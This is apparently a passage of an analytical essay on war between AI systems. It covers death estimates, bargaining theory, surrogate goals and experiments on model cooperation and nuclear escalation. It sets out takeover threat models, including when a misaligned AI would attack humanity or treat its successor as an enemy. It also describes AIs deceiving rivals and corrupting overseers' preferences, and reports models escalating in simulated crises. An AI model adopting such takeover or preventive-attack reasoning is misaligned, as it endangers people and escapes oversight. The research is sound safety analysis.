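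Levin expects extremes mainly because humans would fight back rather than watch the oceans boil. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. An AI would need oddly precise preferences to kill billions as a side effect of growth and then let the rest live. It would have to care enough about humans to disarm them without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing most of them later.

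He also argues that societies tend to hold together up to a point and then collapse suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also thinks that about half of humanity is a narrow range for the death toll to fall in. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers. An AI that is rapidly growing more powerful will probably be able to kill far more people than exist, so it would be a coincidence if it killed only about half of them.

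These arguments are fairly good for a superintelligence that faces humanity alone, but less convincing for a war between AIs, which Levin doesn't discuss. An AI fighting another AI may stop attacking once its rival surrenders or loses its data centers, even if many people are still alive. Past wars have usually ended well short of extermination. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. If Greenblatt is right about nuclear war, a nuclear war between AIs would also fall in Levin's middle range.

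But people who survive the war might still be killed afterwards. The winner may be a misaligned AI, left with a ruined planet and frightened survivors who now know how dangerous it is. Levin's argument about resistance would then apply to the winner. An early settlement between the AIs could leave more people alive, but only if those people would still be safe under it.

### How much of the total could be due to war

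Greenblatt's parts put an upper limit on what rivalry between AIs contributes, if we are willing to do some rough arithmetic.

For industrial expansion, a race can account for at most about 14 of the 30 percentage points. Before the adjustment for AIs that don't want to grow, there is a 15% chance that the AIs have no motivation to spare us, and about a 13% chance (0.85 × 0.15) that they have some but not enough. A race makes a difference only in the second case, which is a little under half of the total, because AIs with no motivation to spare us would kill us even without a race.

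The takeover kills 25% of people in the 85% of cases where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, which contributes about 21 percentage points to the expected share of people killed. Rivalry might cause all of these deaths or none of them. The active wish to kill people has no obvious connection with rivalry, so we can leave it out.

That gives a range of 0 to about 35% of humanity, given a takeover. With 8 billion people alive, that is between 0 and about 2.8 billion deaths, out of the roughly 4 billion that Greenblatt expects in total.

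The top of the range is not very plausible, because it requires that impatience and mistakes never stop an AI from sparing people, and that an AI never kills anyone during a takeover just because it is afraid of humans. The bottom is plausible only if Soares is right that one AI would win too quickly for rivals to matter. Suppose that a race accounts for a third of the 14 points, because it is one of three reasons on Greenblatt's list, and that rivalry causes a quarter of the deaths in the takeover. Then about 10% of humanity, or 800 million people, would die because of rivalry. Nothing in Greenblatt's notes supports those fractions, and changing them could easily double or halve the estimate. The estimate also includes people who die because AIs race each other without fighting, so the share who die because AIs fight would be lower.

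Christiano's ranking suggests a higher number. He puts conflict between AIs first among four reasons. If those four cover every case and don't overlap, the first must account for at least a quarter. If the total chance of billions of deaths given a takeover is about 50%, the chance that conflict between AIs causes them would be between 12% and 50%. This reads a lot into a quick comment, and he was ranking reasons for humanity to die, which isn't quite the same as billions of deaths. Still, anyone who shares his view should think that war is a major part of the danger.

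If wars between AIs tend to kill many people but not everyone, they would have to fit within the 8% chance Levin gives to such outcomes, which contributes about 4 of his 33 percentage points of expected deaths. If they usually end in extinction, his numbers set no useful limit on the deaths they could cause.

All of these ranges leave out some wars. Greenblatt counts only takeovers by misaligned AIs that no group of humans controls. This excludes a war between AIs that faithfully serve the United States and China, however many people it kills, and the case that most interests McCluskey, in which a mostly aligned AI attacks a rival and wins. It also excludes any war that ends with humans still in charge. Deaths in these wars would add to the range above.

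The poll in *quick polls on agi doom* asked about mass loss of life given artificial general intelligence, whether or not there is a takeover, so it covers deaths from wars between AIs. The median answer was 15%. Only 12 people answered, and although the poll mentioned war between AIs as something to consider, it didn't ask how much of each estimate came from that possibility.

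## The Center on Long-Term Risk's test of whether such work can help

Even if a war between AIs would kill hundreds of millions of people, work to prevent it is useful only if it can change what the AIs do. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni set out two conditions for this in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the first of a sequence of posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the range of work that humans can. The Center, a research group in London, is mainly concerned with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, but the conditions apply to deaths too.

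### The two conditions

The authors argue that conflict-specific work can make a difference only if both of these are true:

- AIs that are capable enough to fight a costly war would not always avoid it on their own.
- Intent alignment is either not sufficient to prevent such a war or not necessary for making it less likely.

If the first condition is false, AIs will make peace without our help. If the second is false, alignment would prevent every such war and nothing would help without it, so people who worry about war should work on alignment instead.

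The first condition can hold in two ways. AIs might lack some ability they need to avoid a war, and so fight one that leaves all of them worse off. Or there might be no peaceful outcome that they would all prefer to war, even though the war could be terrible for humans.

The Center considers only technical work on the AIs themselves, not treaties or regulation. Its examples include tools that let AIs inspect each other, bargaining protocols, and training that doesn't reward spite. Another example is learning what people want in ways that correct for common mistakes about bargaining, such as believing that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

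### Why rational rivals might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some peaceful split that leaves both better off than fighting would. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states fight anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to a war between AIs and humans, and much of it carries over to a war between AIs.

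Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, and each loses 10 whoever wins. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. The range is 20 wide because that is the total they would lose by fighting.

Now suppose that A is growing quickly and will have a 90% chance of winning tomorrow.

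| | Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 60% | 90% |
| Value of war to A | 50 | 80 |
| Value of war to B | 30 | 0 |
| A's share in a deal that beats war for both | 50 to 70 | 80 to 100 |
| B's share in such a deal | 30 to 50 | 0 to 20 |

Tomorrow A won't settle for less than 80, so B can then expect at most 20. If B fights today, it expects 30. So if neither side can enjoy the prize until after tomorrow, and A cannot bind itself, B fights today. Both sides would do better than in a war if B got 40 and A kept 60. But B can't rely on a promise from A to leave it 40, because tomorrow A will be strong enough to take back at least half of that. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but one side can't be trusted to keep it.

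By the same arithmetic, B has to fight only if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 20 percentage points, which is the two sides' combined losses from fighting as a share of the prize. If A's chance rose only to 75%, B could still hope for as much as 35 tomorrow, and waiting might be better than fighting. If each side's losses from fighting were 30 instead of 10, the shift would have to exceed 60 points. So an AI that cares about the people a war would kill, and counts their deaths among its losses, can tolerate a rival whose power grows much faster.

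In the middle period, the declining AI is often the leader. Suppose its chance of winning is about to fall from 60% to 30%. Fighting today is worth 50 to it, but the best deal it could get tomorrow is worth only 40, so it attacks. A fall to 50% would allow a settlement, though the leader might still attack if it expected bad terms.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large and sudden shifts in power. AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power. New abilities sometimes appear abruptly. AI systems may also improve themselves, with each improvement making the next one faster. He cites Fearon's argument that rational rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, so sudden shifts are the most dangerous. One of his examples of a state acting to prevent such a shift is Israel, which attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

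His examples are about AI gaining on humanity. Two AIs might improve at the same speed, and then neither would gain on the other and the problem would disappear. It comes back if they improve at different times, because the lead could then change hands every few months, and each time an AI was about to lose it, that AI might see its last chance to attack while ahead.

Some deals would also change the balance of power. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that lets whoever holds it threaten the other side. He expects the same problem in bargaining over whether AIs may improve themselves. It would also arise if AIs tried to divide the world's data centers, since whichever AI got more could use them to demand the rest. Distant galaxies would be easier to divide because neither side can reach them for a long time, but the AI that controls the Earth in the meantime may be the only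 one that ever gets there.

### Why an AI that wants to take over might not wait

A writer on the EA Forum uses a simpler model to show why an AI that wants to take over the world can't wait forever. Each year the AI gets better at defeating humanity, but developers also release more AIs that it would have to defeat afterwards. If all the AIs are equally strong, its chance of taking over is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of competing AIs, including itself.

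Suppose that an AI starts alone with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. If this chance doubles every year and the number of AIs grows by 50% a year, then after three years its overall chance is 8% divided by 3.4, or about 2.4%, so it does better to wait. If instead its chance of defeating humanity grows by 50% a year and the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance after three years is 3.4% divided by 8, or about 0.4%. An AI that is worse at improving itself therefore has to act sooner, and in this case it should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail.

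The competitors can also come from the same company. Each new version of a model may have slightly different goals, so an AI may regard its own successor as an enemy. A version still in testing that knows its developers are about to change it has especially little time to act.

The writer doubts that such AIs would cooperate for long. In one example, two AIs that both wait get 50 each. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10, and if both attack, each gets 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma because attacking is better whatever the other AI does, but attacking a peaceful partner gains only 1 more than waiting. If it were worth 49 instead of 51, each AI would prefer to wait as long as it expected the other to wait. McCluskey's slight preference for peace could therefore change the outcome, provided that each AI could tell that the other had it.

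The model leaves out bargaining. The writer assumes that an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants pencils must eventually fight to the death, but they could divide the universe instead, and if they could trust each other, both would do better than in a war. Since the writer thinks taking over the world is very hard, the rush to attack is also partly reassuring, because weak AIs would keep trying and failing, which would give humans plenty of warning before a strong one tried.

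### Secrets, clashing demands and spite

Even if power isn't shifting, the two sides may disagree about who would win. In the example with a prize of 100, suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks A has only a 50% chance. A expects 70 from a war and B expects 40. These add up to 110, but there is only 100 to share, so they fight. As before, the threshold is 20 points, and if they disagree by more than that, no deal is acceptable to both.

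They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Revealing an advantage may also remove it. For example, if A knows about a secret flaw in B's software, A can't prove the flaw exists without giving B a chance to fix it.

Goldstein thinks AI makes such disagreements more likely, partly because its capabilities are hard to measure, as Rendall and colleagues also note. Nobody has ever fought a war of this sort, and AI systems may behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training. These reasons apply to AIs estimating each other's strength, at least until they find better tests than ours. Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs would analyze evidence very differently, and that many humans would never take an AI seriously as an opponent. Two AIs trained on similar data are less likely to have these last two problems.

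Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni add two causes of war that better information and reliable promises wouldn't remove. One is miscoordination. Suppose that A and B agree on the odds and each can bind itself to a demand. A commits to accepting no less than 68, and B, before hearing of this, commits to no less than 45. Either demand alone would have led to a deal, but together they come to 113, so the ability to make firm commitments causes a war that neither side wanted.

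The other is a preference for conflict itself, such as spite. Suppose that each AI counts a point lost by its rival as half a point gained for itself. The range of deals that both prefer to war then shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63, because each still loses 10 points in a war but gets some satisfaction from the other's losses. A disagreement or power shift of only 7 points could start a war, instead of 20. If they cared about the rival's losses as much as their own gains, the range would shrink to nothing, and they couldn't find a deal that both preferred to war. An AI that enjoys risk would also be harder to satisfy, because it would prefer a 60% chance of winning everything to a guaranteed 60% share.

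### Keeping a war limited

How AIs fight also matters for humans. Goldstein describes a game in which both sides are better off if they keep a war limited, but each should go all out if it expects the other to. Human armies have often kept wars limited by using obvious stopping points that both sides recognize, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when they apply to both sides. For example, an army has a reason to spare the enemy's civilians if it wants the enemy to spare its own.

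Goldstein fears that a war between AIs and humans would be total, because an AI may have no civilians. Two AIs would have more in common, since both have data centers, chips and copies of themselves that they would like to keep. They might therefore manage to limit a war in ways that protect those things. But those limits wouldn't have to protect people. Two AIs would gain little from a ban on biological weapons, for example, because they can't catch diseases. Goldstein also points out that data centers may be inside cities, so even a war confined to attacks on data centers could kill many people nearby.

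He suggests creating such limits deliberately, for instance by publishing in advance which computing cluster would be destroyed in retaliation for the destruction of each city. This could deter an AI that values the cluster, but it seems to require humans who are still able to carry out the threat, or an AI that will do it for them.

### Could AIs prove that they will keep a deal?

Some people think that very capable AIs will solve these problems. On this view, sufficiently rational AIs never go to war with each other, because both sides can work out who would probably win and divide the prize accordingly. If they can't agree on the odds, they could fight a simulated war, or a real one in a small part of the universe, and promise to accept the result. Or they could build a new AI that combines their goals, much as in McCluskey's ideal deal.

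All of these depend on enforcement. Suppose A would win a war with 90% probability, and the two sides agree to roll a ten-sided die instead. If A loses the roll, it can still go to war, so B's chance of losing everything is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%, which is worse for B than an immediate war. A merger has the same weakness while it is under way. If both AIs have to hand over their weapons to the new AI, each would like the other to go first.

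If B could read A's code and see that A will keep its promise tomorrow, B would have no reason to attack today. Reading code could also help with secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies agents that can read each other and reveal private information only under certain conditions. In principle, A could let B check for the secret flaw after B had bound itself to give A a larger share if the flaw existed.

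But A has to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs. When a reader of the Center's sequence asked how A could do this, a co-author called the question important and said that enthusiasts can overstate the case for optimism. The co-author knew of no paper that explains how an AI would get good enough evidence, and had assumed that AGIs might find solutions that humans can't foresee. But AGIs might also find new ways to deceive each other, and the co-author didn't know which ability would grow faster.

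Other readers discussed ways of doing it. A could let B read its code directly from the machine it was running on, but A might have copies elsewhere, including some that are switched off and set to start later. B could run a copy of A in a simulation to see what it does, but the copy might notice and behave well. Full access would also be dangerous for A because it would reveal A's weaknesses to its rival. A trusted third party could run both AIs on its own servers and vouch for them. Today a cloud company or a government might be able to do this, but to enforce a deal between two AIs that can each nearly conquer the world, the third party would have to be a great power itself.

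The Center on Long-Term Risk names two general barriers. First, adopting the technology that makes cooperation possible may be risky early in a period with several powerful AIs. An AI that spent a month rebuilding itself so that others could verify its promises might fall behind a rival that spent the month on weapons. Second, there are computational limits on how well one AI can check another, and more intelligence may not remove them.

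So the first condition seems likely to hold in the middle period, even if it fails later. AIs that have had years to build trusted hardware and inspect each other may well be better than humans at keeping the peace. But the AIs that matter here would have to keep the peace while the lead was changing, with whatever tools existed at the time. The case is weaker if power changes slowly or war would do great damage to both sides, because then the AIs could make peace without much trust.

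### Making failed bargaining less harmful

If AIs will sometimes fail to reach a deal, one option is to make the failure less destructive, for example by giving an AI a surrogate goal. This is an extra goal, added so that others will threaten it instead of something you care about.

Suppose a rival threatens to release a virus unless your AI surrenders its data centers. You could have trained your AI beforehand to care just as much about the rival destroying a certain number of the rival's own factories. You would choose the number so that destroying them is as bad for the rival as releasing the virus. The rival can now threaten to destroy its factories instead, with the same chance of getting what it wants. Your AI might still give in. But if it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival loses some factories and nobody dies.

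The rival has to believe that your AI cares about the factories. The rival also needs a reason to threaten them instead of people, since threatening people works equally well. Your AI could provide one by being slightly less willing to give in to threats against people, but this could backfire if the rival didn't know about the surrogate goal or didn't understand it.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model works for. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. They wanted the model to give in to the surrogate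 threat exactly as often as it would to the original.

Simply explaining this in the prompt worked poorly, but two other methods worked well. One was fine-tuning the model on examples. The other used three prompts: one to check whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, one to translate it into the ordinary threat, and one to get a response to the translation. The last prompt left out the surrogate threat, so the model answering it couldn't reason that burned money does no harm.

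Oesterheld and colleagues also checked that the models didn't start protecting money for its own sake, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

The experiment used old models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they chose only whether to give in to a threat. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to tell them not to. The experiment shows that a developer can install a simple surrogate goal without much damage to the rest of the model's behavior, but it doesn't test whether a suspicious rival would believe the model had that goal.

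Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the rules of a conflict that leaves no side worse off and at least one better off. This holds however the sides would have behaved under the old rules, so nobody has to predict who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each can dare or swerve. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

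| Choices (first player, second player) | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new game, the players make the same choices, but only on paper, and have agreed in advance what they will really do for each pair of choices. If both write "dare," they crash only 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2. The gains in the other three rows come from an extra move, conceding completely, that the second player would never make voluntarily. The second player gets nothing from this move, but the first gets 8, more than the two could otherwise get in total. The first player then gives the second between 3 and 5 of the 8.

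Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same, and a player who would have dared in the old game should still dare. Both players can therefore accept the new rules even if each expects the other to back down. If the crash is a war, two AIs that both refuse to yield would now fight in 5 cases out of 12 instead of every time.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that such improvements are much more common in randomly generated games when players can pay each other. They also show that a player can sometimes make an improvement possible by promising to destroy some of their own resources. If the players can sell an outside party a contract that depends on what they write down, an improvement exists in almost any game where they could gain by cooperating.

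Two related papers cover who could introduce such rules and how anyone would check them. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) is about someone who must choose which of two games other people will play and wants to be sure of picking the better one without predicting their moves. A developer or government that sets the rules for AIs would be in this position. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) is about improvements that use only commitments others can later verify were kept. Checking afterwards is easier than inspecting an AI's intentions in advance, but it helps little if the AI that broke its promise has already won.

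The main limitation of this approach is that it deals only with miscoordination and threats among parties that can already make binding agreements. In the example where B attacks because A will be stronger tomorrow, B isn't making a threat, and the problem is that A can't bind itself. Safe Pareto improvements might prevent wars that begin as failed blackmail, but they do little about preventive war unless someone first solves the commitment problem.

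### How aligned AIs might still go to war

The second condition is about whether alignment would be enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) covers only wars that the AIs' overseers would not have endorsed after careful reflection at the time they deployed the AIs. This leaves out wars that governments knowingly order their AIs to fight.

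An aligned AI should try to find out what its overseers want, especially before doing something irreversible like starting a war. So an unendorsed war requires two failures. First, the AI must lack some ability it needs for cooperation, or misunderstand what its overseers want from it in a conflict. Second, asking them must fail to prevent the war. The paper describes several ways this could happen.

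- Developers might lock in a design that can't solve commitment or information problems. An AI that nobody else can inspect, for instance, may be unable to prove its good intentions however good they are.
- An AI might unintentionally corrupt its overseers' preferences. If it advises them on bargaining for months, they may gradually come to approve of a hard line that they would once have rejected. The AI can then consult them as often as it likes without avoiding the war.
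- A catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct an AI that has misunderstood them.

The misunderstanding could be about how bad a war would be, or about how the overseers would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. The second is harder to check because most people have never thought about how they would want to approach such a problem.

A bad commitment is perhaps the simplest case. Suppose that two aligned AIs serve owners who would each be content with 45% of the prize. Each AI, trying to get its owner a better deal, irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 60%. When the owners find out, both want to back down, but their AIs no longer can.

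These cases are possible, but an AI able to fight for control of the world should be able to see that irrevocable commitments are dangerous, and it could ask its overseers before making one. The worry is more convincing if the AI has to act within minutes, or if it thinks that whoever commits first will win. McCluskey's case is less clear, because if a mostly aligned AI attacks a rival that it believes would destroy everything people value, its overseers might endorse the attack after reflection. The Center's argument would then not apply, although billions of people could still die.

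The authors also discuss whether this work can wait. Aligned AI assistants may one day do research much faster than humans, including research on avoiding war. For that reason, the authors would leave those assistants the questions that can wait, and think now about how to use them to prevent conflict. But waiting could be a mistake if the first very capable AIs aren't aligned and won't help, or if the middle period arrives before the assistants have had time to do anything.

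### Making a misaligned AI less spiteful

The Center's researchers think that if alignment fails altogether, developers would find it hard to control in detail how a misaligned AI bargains, but might still influence something as basic as whether it is spiteful.

Their argument depends on the order in which an AI develops. At some point in training, it may begin to behave well only because it understands that its developers are testing it. Rewards and punishments can change its goals before that point, even if it has already picked up a goal its developers didn't intend, but they may not afterward.

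In the Center's example, two AI security systems each guard a vault and report on it to human overseers. The overseers train them together and repeatedly keep whichever gets the higher score. Each system can then do better by raising its own score or lowering the other's, so the training may favor systems that want to harm each other. The developers may not know exactly which goals the systems will learn, but they can predict that this sort of competition encourages spite, and can avoid it by scoring each system separately.

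The other example is human evolution. Someone watching it might not have predicted that people would care about music or religion, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another, because their ancestors' survival depended partly on what happened to others.

Spite is dangerous if the AI learns a general habit of working out what others want and opposing it, though spite toward a single training partner might not matter much. The authors think the general habit is more likely if many different training environments reward spite, because one habit is simpler to learn than a separate spiteful behavior for each environment. Removing competitive games from training would not be enough to prevent this, since even an AI trained alone encounters other agents in its training material.

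This precaution takes fairly little effort and doesn't require solving alignment first. But spite is only one cause of war. An AI without spite would still attack in the example where its rival's chance is about to rise from 60% to 90%.

### What the authors recommend

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni favor two directions for research. One is to work out how overseers should use aligned AIs in bargaining, so that the AIs don't make catastrophic commitments early on. They would like this research to produce a manual for overseers, which might tell them to stop their AIs from reasoning about certain subjects, such as what distant superintelligences might do.

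The other is to find out how conflict-seeking preferences and inflexible commitments arise in training, and how to detect and prevent them. This could help whether or not alignment succeeds. Both would benefit from measuring how today's language models behave in conflicts, which researchers have since begun to do.

The authors say their argument doesn't settle how important any of this is. They assume, without arguing for it, that the expected losses from war between AIs are large enough to deserve attention. They expect critics to disagree mostly about how likely the various conflicts are, how much damage they would do, how far developers could influence an AI that isn't aligned, and how well each measure would work compared with alignment research. They don't estimate any of these. They conclude that work aimed specifically at conflict deserves some of the effort that goes into AI safety,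 but accept that alignment research may still be the better way to prevent a war.

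## Experiments on how language models cooperate and escalate

Researchers have had language models play cooperation games and lead countries in simulated nuclear crises, and have tried to train them to be more cooperative. None of these models could have fought for control of anything, but the experiments are the best available evidence on whether McCluskey's measures would work.

### Cooperation games

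McCluskey was most encouraged by *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Vallinder and Hughes. They had 12 copies of a language model play the Donor Game, in which each copy starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round, half the copies can give some of their units to a partner, which receives twice as much. All the copies end up with far more if they all give generously, but any one copy does better by keeping what it has.

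Partners never meet twice, so all a copy can gain by giving is a reputation. The next donor paired with that copy sees how much it gave last time and how the recipient of that gift had behaved before. After 12 rounds, the six richest copies survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The game runs for 10 generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three of its five runs. GPT-4o's groups became slightly poorer over the generations in all five, and several of Gemini 1.5 Flash's groups made progress before their cooperation collapsed. A small difference at the start may have determined Claude's results. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its units in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failed ones. With only five runs, this pattern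 could also be due to chance.

Every group in the experiment consisted of copies of a single model, so Claude was cooperating with copies of itself. McCluskey took the experiment to show that Claude cooperates much more with other language models than its competitors do, but it didn't test rival models from different companies, the case that worries him.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was a prisoner's dilemma that both players knew would last 10 rounds. In each round, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

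The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people playing a single round. The models differed much less in games of competition and coordination, so a model's skill at games doesn't determine how cooperative it is. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each company trains its models. That supports McCluskey's view that developers can influence these dispositions, although nobody knows which part of the training matters, and the companies don't seem to have chosen these rates.

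The rates also change a lot from one generation to the next. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. A company that had made one model cooperative would therefore have to test the next one afresh.

The last round of the game is the most relevant to a struggle for control, because a rival that has lost everything can't retaliate later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it didn't apply the usual reasoning about last rounds.

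Its other choices fit the second explanation quite well. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If about 60% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, this pattern alone would lead Opus to cooperate roughly 57% of the time in round ten. So Opus may have treated the last round like any other. That would be good news if it also treated a chance to seize power like any other decision, but we can't learn from a game whether it would.

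There is little evidence on the strongest models. Affonso ran them only once in each setting, and only against simple fixed strategies such as always defecting. Most of the models that played each other were cheaper ones.

Some earlier experiments suggested that models cooperate less when they reason more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested groups that mixed GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The groups played a game in which contributions to a common pot benefit everybody. Over 100 runs per condition, groups with a larger share of o1 cooperated less and earned less. Google's reasoning model was also less cooperative than its ordinary one. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in such games.

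Affonso's results don't fit a general rule that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its ordinary form and 26.5% in its reasoning form. The two forms of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other, and the most capable Claude models were the most cooperative of all. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than whether they reason. If reasoning did generally reduce cooperation, that would be bad for McCluskey's proposal, because an AI able to fight for control of the world will presumably reason very well.

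### Telling models that they are alike

McCluskey would like AIs to know how similar they are to one another, and to follow a decision theory that gives this some weight. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and told each that it resembled the other player to some degree between 0% and 100%. They sampled each decision 10 times.

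When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. *CoopEval* (2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, had found the same. Models that cooperate in repeated games may therefore do so largely because there is a next round.

Similarity changed the behavior of most models. Six always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 80% and above. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but went back to always defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

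Kundu and colleagues describe the reasoning with a simple model. Let b be the chance that if one player changes its choice, the other makes the same change. Suppose that both players are cooperating, with the payoffs from Affonso's game. A player who switches to defecting gets 1 if the other switches too and 5 if it doesn't:

expected payoff = b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

Cooperating yields 3, so it is at least as good as defecting whenever b is 50% or more. If b is zero, this is ordinary game theory, in which each player takes the other's choice as fixed.

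The required similarity rises with the payoff from betrayal. If the payoff from betraying a cooperator were 10 instead of 5, the expected payoff from switching would be 10 − 9b, and b would have to be at least 78%. A successful surprise attack could win an AI far more than a fair settlement would, so two AIs would need to be very similar for this reasoning to stop them from attacking each other.

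The model also assumes that both players face the same choice. In the middle period, a leader who is losing ground faces a different choice from a challenger who is gaining it, so the leader's decision is weaker evidence about what the challenger will do.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good way to reason. According to causal decision theory, a player should ignore the similarity because its choice doesn't cause the other player's. Evidential decision theory treats a player's choice as evidence about the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, which explains why it defected even at 100%. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favorable to the evidential view, so this measure might become easier to apply as AI improves.

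When the models explained their choices, they mostly talked about getting the best result for themselves and rarely about the total benefit to both players. Their cooperation therefore doesn't require kindness, which suits McCluskey's purpose because a selfish AI would also have a reason to keep the peace.

Unfortunately, it took little evidence of similarity to persuade the models. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were pure noise. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. An AI that trusted a rival on such grounds could be attacked if the rival didn't reason the same way. If the trusting AI was the better aligned of the two, humans would lose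 as well.

Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. A struggle for control could easily involve more than two.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Cooperation games leave out threats, weapons and misunderstandings, which researchers have added by having models play national leaders. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the scenario's framing strongly affected the models.

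In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcements didn't have to be honest. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that side knew it was an accident.

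The table gives the share of games in which each model went at least this far.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Fought an all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice further. Gemini chose it once on purpose.

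Eight of the 30 actions conceded something to the other side, and no model chose any of them, however badly it was losing. The mildest action a model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes.

Deadlines made a large difference, and a leading AI whose rival is catching up faces something like a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in its four games without a deadline and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with one. Payne scored actions on a scale where the use of tactical nuclear weapons is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it safe. However, the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't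 completely separate the two effects.

Some of the games pitted a rising power against a declining one. In all of these, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted. This is the logic of preventive war, but the scenario partly suggested it. In one game, for example, Claude cited its instructions, which said the opportunity might not come again. The games show that models can make the argument for attacking early, but not whether they would make it unprompted.

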